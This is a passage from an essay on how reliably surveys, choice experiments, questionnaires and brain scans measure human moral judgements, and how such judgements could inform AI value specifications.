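A follow-up question could help distinguish these explanations. If the patients seem equally deserving to the doctor, an extra year of expected life for one of them should settle the choice. If she is torn about whether drinking should count, an extra year probably won't help. If she finds both options unacceptable, she needs a third.

### What a researcher would have to ask

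To tell credence and importance apart, a researcher has to ask about them separately. The researcher would first ask the woman how sure she is that eating meat is wrong or, in wording that doesn't assume moral facts, how settled her view is. The researcher would then ask what she would give up to avoid eating meat if she were convinced it was wrong, and how much she would lose by abstaining if she were convinced it was harmless. The last two answers need a common unit, such as money or hours of work, so that the researcher can compare them.

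Researchers could use these answers to work out what she should do under different rules, then see which rule fits her actual choice. If a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an act is a wrong with a value of −100, two cases are enough to distinguish three simple rules.

| Rule | Abstaining costs 5 | Abstaining costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Abstain | Eat meat |
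| Follow the most likely view | Eat meat | Eat meat |
| Avoid the worst possible result | Abstain | Abstain |

She might give up meat at one meal in five, to match her credence, rather than follow any of these rules. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defends a response of this kind for someone dividing donations between global health and future generations. In some experiments on empirical uncertainty, many people divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities. A test that offered only all-or-nothing choices would not detect this.

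None of the experiments above collected all of these answers from the same people. Cohen and colleagues came closest in their third study, which had 717 participants and found that the outcomes people wanted in moral dilemmas tended to be the ones people judged right. But different participants reported the desires and the moral judgements, and nobody said how serious a wrong would be, so the study can't show whether people multiply credence by importance.

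In 2024, Theisen wrote that theories of how people actually choose under normative uncertainty were largely missing. He cited a few first steps, including an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger on how moral advice from experts affects charitable giving. A direct test would have to measure credence and importance separately and compare people's choices with the predictions of several rules. Without such a test, a developer who programs a system to maximise expected choiceworthiness can't claim to be copying how people decide.

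## How reliable are the methods, compared with one another?

Someone who is torn about a moral question may answer it one way today and the opposite way next week. If many people do this, a survey that asks everyone once will record partly their values and partly their mood that day. A developer who wants to rely on the survey should check whether the same people would give similar answers later, whether a different method would lead to a similar conclusion, and whether other researchers would get the same result from new participants. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a questionnaire might give each American nearly the same score every month, even though the items in each of its scales correlate poorly in Korea and its scores hardly predict what anyone does.

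### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, almost all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each story, one person's death would save five others. Participants rated whether the agent should go ahead, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 meaning neither. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

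Researchers usually summarize such data with the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It averaged 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that psychologists often regard as adequate. But a correlation doesn't show how often people changed their ratings, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted the changes. On average, 49 percent of ratings changed, typically by about two points. Fourteen percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, which means that a participant first said the agent should sacrifice someone and then said he should not, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Another 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint.

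Fifty-four percent of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, and most of those who did reversed only one or two, so a few careless people did not cause all the reversals. The reversal rate also varied by story, from 8 percent in a transplant case to 20 percent in a case about gas. Some psychologists have used a single dilemma to measure how utilitarian a person is. At the average reversal rate, about one person in seven would give the opposite verdict a week later.

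An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their own result as a replication. The match is less impressive than it looks because the two figures measure different things. Helzer's team correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, while the newer figure is an average of correlations for single dilemmas. A person's average should be more stable than any one answer because random variation partly cancels out in an average.

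### Did people have a reason to change?

Unstable answers would be less worrying if people had changed them for the better after thinking the cases over. To test whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session, again about a week later, and analysed the answers of 241 people.

People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again before the third, which returned them to their original side. A verdict changed for a good reason should last. Tests of reflection and open-mindedness did not predict who would change their ratings, and had at most weak and contradictory links with reversals. When the researchers asked directly, 16 percent of participants said that thinking about or discussing a story had changed their mind, but they accounted for only about 19 percent of the reversals.

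Each piece of evidence has a weakness. People often can't say what influenced them, and one of the tests of reflection was unreliable. People whose views are close to the midpoint also tend to cross it repeatedly, which could produce the pattern in the third session even if other participants had changed their views for good reasons. But all three results agree, and together they make it unlikely that reasons explain most of the changes.

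Other possible explanations are that people clicked carelessly, or that different moods and surroundings affected their answers in different weeks. If people clicked carelessly, their convictions could be steadier than their answers, but a developer with only the answers would still have the same problem.

### Questionnaires over time

Scores on the original MFQ are about as stable as verdicts on dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations:

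| Foundation | Graham and colleagues (2011) | Curry and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The same questionnaire looks adequate in one study and poor in the other, so reliability depends on the people tested and the interval between tests as well as on the questions. The reliability of older tests of moral reasoning varies just as much, from 0.44 for an interview to 0.72 for a short written measure.

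The comparison is kind to questionnaires, because each MFQ score averages six answers, while the 0.66 for dilemmas describes one. If the accidents that affect each answer are independent, psychologists can predict how much averaging helps:

reliability of the average of k measurements = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one measurement. Asking someone to judge a dilemma on two occasions and averaging the ratings should therefore raise the reliability from 0.66 to 1.32/1.66 = 0.80. Few surveys do this, although it takes little extra effort.

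Purity has the highest retest correlation in both columns. But in the revised questionnaire, comparisons between countries are least secure for Purity, because its items work differently in different places. People can answer a question consistently over time even when people elsewhere understand it differently.

### Choosing between the same patients again

Dilemmas about pushing people off bridges may seem too strange to be a fair test. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used choices between kidney patients, which are closer to the decisions that developers want to automate. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a new order. The researchers analysed data from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

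For each repeated pair, they calculated:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times the person saw the pair

Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has an instability of 20 percent. When nearly all participants agreed about a pair, instability was at most 1 percent. For the four pairs that clearly divided participants, it averaged between 10 and 14 percent, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent.

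Stability depended more on how close the decision was than on how many attributes the patients differed on. The patients differed on five attributes in one easy pair and all three hard pairs of the larger study, yet stability was 99 percent for the easy pair and 86 to 88 percent for the hard ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each person's weights and used them to score the patients. People were steadier when one patient scored well above the other (a correlation of 0.43 in the hard cases). Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

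The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers. If a woman's weights favour patient A by only 0.2, she should choose A 55 percent of the time, so if she answers the same question twice, her answers will differ about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Her changing answers may only mean that she finds the patients almost equally deserving. Asking her only once would lose this useful information.

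The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, simple linear models of the same person on different days agreed 83 percent of the time, while models of different people agreed 78 percent of the time. Judgements therefore seem to vary almost as much within a person as between people, although these figures exaggerate people's inconsistency because one session provides little data. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed only 89 percent of the time.

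### A larger study, and what instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Only 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the general public's answers may be less stable than those in the study.

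Each session showed six pairs twice. Using the same formula for stability, average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent. It was lowest for the two pairs in which seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient, and higher when the attributes were evenly split. Participants who took more attributes into account also gave less stable answers.

These percentages look small partly because even random answers would give a fairly low figure. Over ten presentations, a person who tossed a coin for every answer would have an average instability of about 38 percent, rather than 50, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. An instability of 20 percent is therefore more than half of what chance alone would produce.

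Some people also appeared to change how they decided. The more stable participants tended to simplify, relying more on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what they thought. The least stable group kept changing how much weight they gave each attribute. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, don't explain why a person's preferences changed.

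The changes made people harder to predict. The researchers trained models on each participant's answers and tested them on held-back answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose repeated answers and apparent weights were both unstable than for those who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model, when it was trained on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors for every group. Among the unstable participants, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. If a hospital surveyed its staff only once, its model would risk becoming less accurate for some of them each week.

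### How well could any model do?

Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict accidents. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any model could reach, given how inconsistent people's answers are. Suppose a man has a stable view about a dilemma, but each time he answers there is a chance *e* that he gives the opposite verdict. Two of his answers differ if exactly one of them departs from his view:

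P(two answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint. Setting 2e(1 − e) to 0.14 puts *e*, the chance that an answer departs from the person's stable view, at about 7.6 percent. A model that predicted everyone's stable views perfectly would therefore match about 92 percent of their answers. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 96 percent for the transplant story, where 8 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, and 89 percent for the gas story.

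The calculation assumes that everyone has a stable view, that departures from it are independent, and that *e* is the same for every person and story. It also reduces a seven-point scale to yes or no and leaves out answers at the midpoint. Relaxing the assumption of equal error can lower the ceiling considerably. For example, if people have no view in 28 percent of cases and answer at random, but always give the same answer in the rest, 14 percent of answers will still change from one week to the next. The best possible model would then correctly predict the stable 72 percent and half of the random 28 percent, a total of 86 percent.

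If people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them out of habit, the true error is larger than 7.6 percent. If some of them changed their view permanently, part of the 14 percent isn't error, and a model updated to reflect the change could be more accurate. Keswani and colleagues' figures don't need to be converted this way, because they already measure how often a person departs from their usual answer. On a pair with 20 percent instability, a model that always predicted the person's usual answer would be right 80 percent of the time.

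A developer should therefore compare a model's accuracy with the ceiling for the same cases, not with 100 percent. A model that matches 90 percent of single answers to sacrificial dilemmas may have little room to improve. The ceiling for predicting what a majority thinks is higher, since random variation in individual answers mostly cancels out in a large group.

### Are brain scans more consistent than answers?

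Researchers usually describe the reliability of fMRI with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between scans of the same person)

If the variance between people is 4 and the variance from noise is 6, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.40, and most of the difference between two people's scans is noise. Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

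In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) collected 1,146 estimates of reliability, expressed as intraclass correlations (ICCs), from 56 articles. The average was 0.397 in experiments where researchers reported every estimate they had calculated, but 0.705 in 13 experiments where they reported only estimates above some threshold. Selective reporting can therefore easily make a method look more reliable than it is. Elliott and colleagues also analysed data from 65 people who had gone through the same scans twice, months apart. Across 11 common tasks, the ICCs for the main target regions of the brain ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. None of these tasks asked for a moral judgement, so scans of moral judgement could be more or less reliable.

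Despite these results, fMRI experiments can detect average responses. Researchers designed most of the tasks to produce the same response in everyone, which leaves only small differences between people to measure. Suppose a region's signal rises by between 0.9 and 1.1 percent in all participants, and each scan adds an error of about 0.3 percentage points. The average rise will be obvious in a modest sample, but the ranking of participants will be mostly due to chance. Greene's comparison of personal and impersonal dilemmas concerned average responses, so low ICCs don't directly undermine it. They are a much more serious problem for using a scan to learn whether a particular person cares about a stranger's pain.

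Subtraction makes the problem worse, and the fMRI contrasts that moral psychologists use are subtractions. If two conditions have the same variance and the same reliability *r*, and people's true and measured responses to them overlap so that the measurements correlate at *c*, then:

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two conditions each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtraction removes the lasting differences between people that the two conditions share and keeps the errors of both. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports good reliability for the separate conditions in some brain areas, but poor reliability for the contrast between judging oneself and judging others.

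Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, objected that reliability depends on what researchers measure. Elliott's team had studied average activity in chosen regions, mostly in small samples. According to the preprint of the commentary, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, measures that combine signals from many parts of the brain have reached ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals, in eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images. The preprint also notes that some uses of fMRI don't require reliable differences between people. Both points are fair. The pattern that Hopp's group hopes will predict judgements of wrongness is one of these newer measures, and may prove more reliable than a regional average. But measures that are reliable for pain may not be reliable for moral judgement, and many of the older findings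 about morality rest on regional averages.

*Striving toward translation* (Elliott, Knodt and Hariri, 2021), a later review of ways to improve the method, still describes the reliability of many widely used measures as low. *The YOUth cohort study* measured both brain activity and behaviour in a task that tested people's ability to hold back a response. The behaviour had an ICC of 0.85, while the two brain contrasts averaged 0.44 and 0.52. Participants behaved consistently, so inconsistent behaviour can't explain much of the noise in the scans.

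### How noise hides a connection

Unreliable measurements also make real connections look weaker than they are. If the errors in two measurements are independent, the attenuation formula gives the correlation that a researcher should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.397 and a verdict on one dilemma has a reliability of 0.66, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.397 × 0.66) = 0.51, even if brain activity and moral judgement correspond perfectly. A more realistic true correlation of 0.30 would shrink to 0.15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation, a study would need about 85 people if the correlation is 0.30, but about 330 if it is 0.15. Studies of moral judgement have often scanned far fewer. Hopp's group scanned 64, which may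 be plenty for comparing two conditions within each brain but is few for relating brain activity to people's politics.

The cap applies to the expected correlation, so a small study can exceed it by luck. A reported correlation of 0.80 between activity in one brain region and one moral verdict should therefore make readers suspicious. Repeating the measurements would raise the cap. By the averaging formula, scanning each person four times would raise the reliability of the brain measure from 0.397 to 0.72, and presenting the dilemma twice would raise the reliability of the verdict to 0.80. Repeating the dilemma takes a minute of each participant's time, while the extra scans require three more visits to a scanner.

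### Do different methods agree?

The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare what people say with what they do. In the mouse experiment at Ghent, students' ratings of ten imaginary dilemmas barely predicted whether they pressed the real button. The reliability of that choice is unknown, because each student made it only once and could not repeat it in the same state of mind after learning that the shocks were fake. If its reliability were 0.40 and that of the averaged ratings 0.80, the expected correlation would be at most 0.57, even if the same attitude produced both. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they do.

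Error probably can't explain the experiment's other main result, that 34 percent of students said they would leave the button alone while only 16 percent of those in the laboratory left it alone. If the true figure were 16 percent in both groups, and students answering on paper gave the wrong answer 7.6 percent of the time, the share on paper would be only about 21 percent. For it to reach 34 percent, more than a quarter of their answers would have to be wrong.

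Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Bigman and Gray's forced choices matched those of the Moral Machine, but this is weak evidence because neither study let people ask for equal treatment. People are more reluctant to give electric shocks to a stranger than to themselves, both when the shocks are real and when they are imaginary, so neither politeness on a survey nor a peculiarity of one laboratory is likely to explain the result.

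### Do findings survive in new samples?

A method can have poor retest reliability and still have a good replication record, because a group's overall result can stay the same while its members change their answers. Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 accept a sacrifice this week. If 70 of them later switch to rejecting it and 70 of the other 400 switch to accepting it, 14 percent of the sample has reversed, but the total is still 600.

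The difference between the switch and footbridge cases is the best-replicated finding in this field. One team found it in 42 countries and another in 45. Explanations of how people reach their verdicts have less support. Experiments with time pressure gave mixed results, and a reanalysis did not support the difference in reaction times that Greene's team reported. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list tiredness, alcohol and a bad smell among the influences that might make verdicts unstable, and cite studies for and against each.

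Experimental philosophers, who use surveys to study intuitions about philosophical cases, have also tested whether experts' moral judgements are more stable than the public's. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which morally irrelevant factors influenced professional philosophers too. A developer can't assume that hiring ethicists to label cases will remove these influences, although none of the reviewed studies measured whether philosophers give the same verdicts from week to week.

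Brain research has the added difficulty that fMRI results depend on many decisions about the analysis. Another team could reasonably report different regions from the same scans if it used a stricter threshold than Greene's team or blurred the images more. New scans add further variation. *Reply to: fMRI replicability depends upon sufficient individual-level data* suggests that typical sample sizes may lead to fairly low replicability, and argues that neither the number of participants nor the amount of data from each is enough alone to predict whether a result will replicate.

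Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, cite "astonishingly low rates of reproducibility" in several areas of science, and propose a coordinated effort to replicate the research on human values that AI designers might use. The effort would cover only "linchpin" results, which support many other conclusions. Researchers would nominate these results and debate which ones to test. The proposal is modelled on the Center for Open Science, which organised large replication projects in psychology and cancer biology.

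They suggest starting with the science of emotion, where researchers disagree about whether evolution built emotions into the brain or people largely construct them through social learning. Sarma and Hay had already proposed giving AI systems a starting point based partly on emotions that humans share with other mammals, so the replications would test part of the basis for that proposal. They recognise that some such disputes are about theory, and suggest workshops and structured debate for those.

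The proposal is sensible, but a designer would probably gain more from replicating results that directly affect a decision. Bigman and Gray's finding about equal treatment is a good candidate because it determines whether a specification should include age and gender at all. Replication would still not establish validity.

The table below compares the methods on the evidence so far. "Gap" means that these studies supply no figure.

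| Method | Same people, measured again | New samples | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | Correlation of 0.66 per dilemma; 14% of ratings cross the midpoint | Strong for the switch and footbridge pattern, mixed for explanations of it | Different motives produce the same answer |
| Questionnaires | Correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 for the MFQ | The MFQ's five factors often fail abroad; the MFQ-2's six fit reasonably well in 19 countries | The choice of items limits which values can appear |
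| Choice experiments | 6–20% instability, highest in hard cases | Moral Machine preferences reappear in American and British samples | Forced choices can hide a wish for equal treatment |
| Choices with real stakes | Gap for retest correlations; about a third switched in Bostyn's experiment with human volunteers | Mixed for the work with mice | Temptation and excuses can hide what people value |
| Task fMRI | Average ICC of 0.40 for common tasks; gap for moral judgement | Possibly fairly low at typical sample sizes | One region can serve many mental processes |
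| Moral Uncertainty Scale | Gap | The same three factors in a second sample | Scores partly reflect general doubt |

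## Whose judgements should count, and in what state of reflection?

Suppose a perfectly reliable survey found that 70 percent of the public would give a liver to a patient who has never drunk rather than to a heavy drinker. A hospital might then reason as follows:

Most people judge that the patient who has never drunk should come first.

Therefore, the software should put that patient first.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first line describes what people think and the second states what ought to happen, so the hospital needs a moral premise to connect them. It could claim that people's judgements are good evidence of what is right, or that a public hospital should respect the public's judgement even when the public is mistaken, much as a government accepts the result of an election.

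Different findings would undermine these two premises. If people rejected the drinker only because the survey listed him second, their answers would be poor evidence of what is right. If the survey had left out everyone with liver disease, the hospital could hardly claim the public's authority, even if the answers were wise.

### Can psychology discredit a moral judgement?

Joshua Greene thinks psychology can show when a judgement is poor evidence. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, begins with research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. This finding alone doesn't show that any decision was unfair, but combined with the moral premise that juries ought to regard race as irrelevant, it implies that some were. The premise doesn't come from science, but the research is needed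 to reach the conclusion.

Greene makes the same kind of argument about trolley dilemmas. His team described four versions of the footbridge case, each to a separate group of people, and asked whether the act was morally acceptable.

| How the agent makes the man fall | Share who accept it |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
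| Opens a trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Personal force matters, meaning roughly that the agent's own muscles push the victim, while touching the man or standing near him makes little difference. Participants might have doubted that pushing would work, but adjusting for what they said they expected to happen reduced the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 percent. Greene adds the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, and concludes that people's judgements about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable. He also thinks this counts against deontological responses in particular, because people who give utilitarian responses simply count the lives.

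Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* had criticised an earlier version of this argument. Berker first argues that deontological responses are not discredited just because they come from emotion, since emotions may help people notice what matters. He argues that an evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit them either, since evolution also shaped the abilities behind utilitarian judgement and mathematics.

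Berker considers the argument about irrelevant features the best of the group, but he thinks it depends entirely on its moral premise and not on the neuroscience. The argument is just as convincing without the word "emotional". He imagines finding that a brain region active during an elementary error of logic is also active when people judge that killing infants is wrong. Nobody would take this as a reason to start killing infants. A scan could at most help us decide where to look for a mistake, and we would then have to find it by thinking about the judgement itself.

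He also doubts that Greene has found the feature that separates the cases. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Pushing the tray swings them clear but crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although it seems as "personal" as pushing the man off the bridge. Whatever does explain people's different verdicts might be morally relevant. A deontologist can also reply that counting lives leaves out something relevant, such as that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gains nothing when the others survive.

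In his reply, Greene agrees that the argument needs a moral premise and that brain scans are not essential to it, since other evidence could support his theory. But he denies that the science therefore contributes nothing to the argument, and the jury example shows that he is right.

His case against deontological responses is much weaker. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, accept that an irrelevant feature influences trolley judgements, but point out that this tells us little. If personal force is irrelevant, people should give the same answer to all four versions in the table. But we can't tell from the percentages whether people are too reluctant to push the man or too willing to drop him through a trapdoor.

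Greene tries to solve this problem with a broader argument. He holds that automatic reactions are unreliable for problems that evolution, culture and experience have not prepared us for, such as climate change, so we should rely on conscious reasoning there. This argument favours utilitarian judgements only if they come from reasoning while deontological judgements come from emotion. The studies using the CNI model count against that division, because they linked reflection to greater sensitivity to norms as well as to consequences. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, also warns against assuming that a judgement is correct because slow thinking produced it. Greene, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, later conceded that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

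A hospital can still use the form of Greene's argument without a brain scanner. If people in a survey more often chose the patient on the left of the screen, everyone would agree to correct for it. If they favoured younger patients, an experiment could show how strongly, but people who think age should matter would not regard the preference as an error. The hospital would have to settle that disagreement by moral argument.

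### Judgements after reflection

Many philosophers would settle the question by a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements she is confident in, looks for principles that explain them, and tests the principles on new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure. She continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

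Suppose a transplant committee is confident that a patient who would gain ten years from a liver should come before one who would gain two. It adopts the principle that each liver should go to whoever would gain the most years. Then someone points out that patients from poor districts tend to die younger, so the principle would give them lower priority. The committee finds this unacceptable and amends the principle to ignore differences in life expectancy that come from poverty. But the amended principle still favours a thirty-year-old over a sixty-five-year-old who will die this week without a transplant. Some members give up their feeling that the older patient should come first, while others amend the principle again, and the two groups may never agree even though both have followed the method.

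People using the "wide" form of the method also consider background theories and scientific evidence. Berker describes a dispute about whether Greene's findings discredit the whole method. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argues that they do, because the method starts from intuitions that people should not trust. Folke Tersman replies that anyone using the wide form can consider evidence that intuitions are unreliable.

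Some AI researchers want a value specification to follow the judgements people would make after reflection instead of those they make now. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. This approach is attractive because a designer wouldn't have to make today's mistakes permanent. But different ways of reflecting might lead to different results, and nobody can observe what people would think under such conditions, so the best available evidence is what happens when real people reflect.

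### What does reflection do to real judgements?

Arguments can sometimes change people's minds. Greene discusses a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. Most people feel an aversion to incest, probably because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit genetic diseases. If he has had a vasectomy and she has had her tubes tied, this danger is almost absent, so the aversion is a poor reason to condemn the couple. Greene admits there could be other reasons, but he cites his research with Paxton and Ungar to report that an argument like this convinces many people.

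People expect to be more stubborn about familiar controversies. A 2022 online survey asked roughly 1,000 Americans about eight moral questions, including abortion, eating meat and closing borders. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their minds. More than 80 percent of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their view on a moral question in the next ten years. People may be bad at predicting this, but the answers suggest that relying on new information to produce agreement would be risky.

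People can also be wrong about why they made a judgement. In an experiment that Greene describes, shoppers chose between pairs of tights in a row and praised the knit or elasticity of the pair they picked. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer those on the right. Someone who reflects on a moral judgement may likewise find a good reason for it that had nothing to do with why she made it.

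Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups, although philosophers might be expected to be less vulnerable because their work involves examining reasons. For example, participants were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they saw the footbridge case first.

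The order of the cases also influenced which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. It would justify treating the two trolley cases differently, so someone who has just judged them alike has a reason to reject it. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which people use principles to correct their judgements of cases. Two philosophers who met the same cases in different orders might reach different sets of beliefs, each of them consistent. However, the evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases, because order affected the philosophers' view of some principles but not others.

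Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and asked them to use the time to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case.

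Besides trolley cases, participants judged a famous problem used to test the effect of wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each programme, and others read how many would die. The options are the same in both versions, but people usually prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

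Philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics to the order of the trolley cases or the wording of the disease problem. The delay did not reduce these effects, and neither did participants' self-reported familiarity with the problems, stability of opinion before the experiment, or expertise on the issues. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) notes that other research has since confirmed these findings. Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that expert judgements may not be stable enough to support philosophical theories.

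Fifteen seconds is a very short time to reflect, and a philosopher who spends a year writing about a case may correct for influences that would affect her answers to a questionnaire. But most people who label examples for an AI system will have closer to 15 seconds than a year, so asking them to think carefully is unlikely to remove those influences.

### Reflection can reveal disagreement

Reflection might make people's judgements less selfish without bringing them closer to agreement. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, tested this in Germany with a version of the dictator game. The poorer of two players could pay 10 tokens, in some rounds to give the other player up to 84 tokens and in other rounds to destroy up to 84 of the other player's tokens. Someone who values efficiency, meaning the largest total, would pay to give but not to destroy,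 while someone who values equality would pay to destroy but not to give. Someone who wants to help whoever has least, as Rawls recommended, would pay for neither, since she is the poorer player.

Some participants had to say which option was morally right in each of the 36 choices before they learned whether they would be the one to decide. When they later made the choices for money, they gave up an average of 71 tokens, compared with 37 among participants who had not answered the moral questions. But their choices were 33 percent more spread out between efficiency and equality, with men moving towards efficiency and women towards equality. Telling participants what most earlier players had chosen made no significant difference.

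Kurschilgen explains the result with a model in which people balance three aims: making money, behaving like others, and following their moral ideal. If *α*, *β* and *γ* are the weights of these aims, then for two people who differ only in their ideals:

difference between their choices = γ / (α + β + γ) × difference between their ideals

For example, if the weights are 2, 1 and 1, the difference between the two people's choices is a quarter of the difference between their ideals. If reflection raises *γ* from 1 to 3, it becomes half, even though neither ideal has changed.

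The experiment doesn't show that reflection drives moral opinions apart, because Kurschilgen did not ask the comparison group for their opinions and so could not measure whether reflection had changed anyone's ideal. More likely, participants already disagreed, and their shared interest in money had hidden this. The screen also reminded players of their earlier moral answers, and some may have wanted to look consistent. Most participants were students, who may disagree less than a whole society does. Even so, a designer who asks people to reflect should not assume they will end up agreeing.

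### Would people accept the result of a better process?

People who disagree about abortion might still agree on a way to decide. The survey of about 1,000 Americans asked whether good social policies come from processes such as democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts, or thinking about an issue for a very long time. It then asked respondents to imagine a future society where everyone was cleverer than the cleverest people today, better educated than professors, and determined to find the best solution. Finally, it asked them to suppose that each process had led that society to the opposite of their own view on abortion.

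Agreement fell at this last step, but on average respondents still agreed with six of the seven approaches, all except adopting whatever policy their friends and family supported. The researchers called this mild evidence that people would accept the result of a good process even when they disliked it, and suggested that AI systems should follow such processes rather than particular moral beliefs.

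The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The respondents worked on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and did not represent the American population. None of the questions mentioned AI. People tend to agree with survey statements, and most respondents expected the processes to produce results closer to their own view. They also approved of several processes that could contradict each other. If a vote permitted abortion and a panel of experts condemned it, we could not tell from the survey which result they would accept. The society in the questions was also imaginary, so respondents had nothing to lose if a process went against their views.

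### Combining judgements that conflict

When people still disagree after reflecting, someone has to combine their judgements, and the result can depend on how the votes are counted. In Kurschilgen's experiment, the moral answers of 47 percent of the deciding players favoured efficiency. Another 18 percent favoured Rawls's ideal of helping whoever has least, 18 percent favoured equality, and 14 percent thought it right to be selfish. If each person voted for one ideal, efficiency would win. But on Kurschilgen's map of possible choices, Rawls's ideal lies between efficiency and equality, and is closer to selfishness than either of them is. If people preferred whichever ideal was closest to their own, Rawls's would beat efficiency by 50 percent to 47 in a vote between the two.

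The choice of method matters even when only five people set the penalty for heavy drinking in a hospital's priority score. Suppose three want no penalty and two want 10 points. The current penalty is 7 points, and it stays unless all five agree to change it. The last two columns of the table show who would get a liver if a heavy drinker were 3 or 5 points ahead of another patient before the penalty is applied.

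| Method | Penalty | Drinker 3 points ahead | Drinker 5 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | Drinker | Drinker |
| Average the weights | 4 | Other patient | Drinker |
| Preserve the distribution | 0 in 60% of cases, 10 in 40% | Drinker, 60% of the time | Drinker, 60% of the time |
| Bargain | 7 | Other patient | Other patient |

Following the majority is easy to explain, but the two people in the minority have no influence, even if they care far more than the other three. Averaging gives them some influence, but it produces a penalty that nobody thinks is right, and it rewards exaggeration. If the two had asked for 20 points instead of 10, the average would have risen from 4 to 8.

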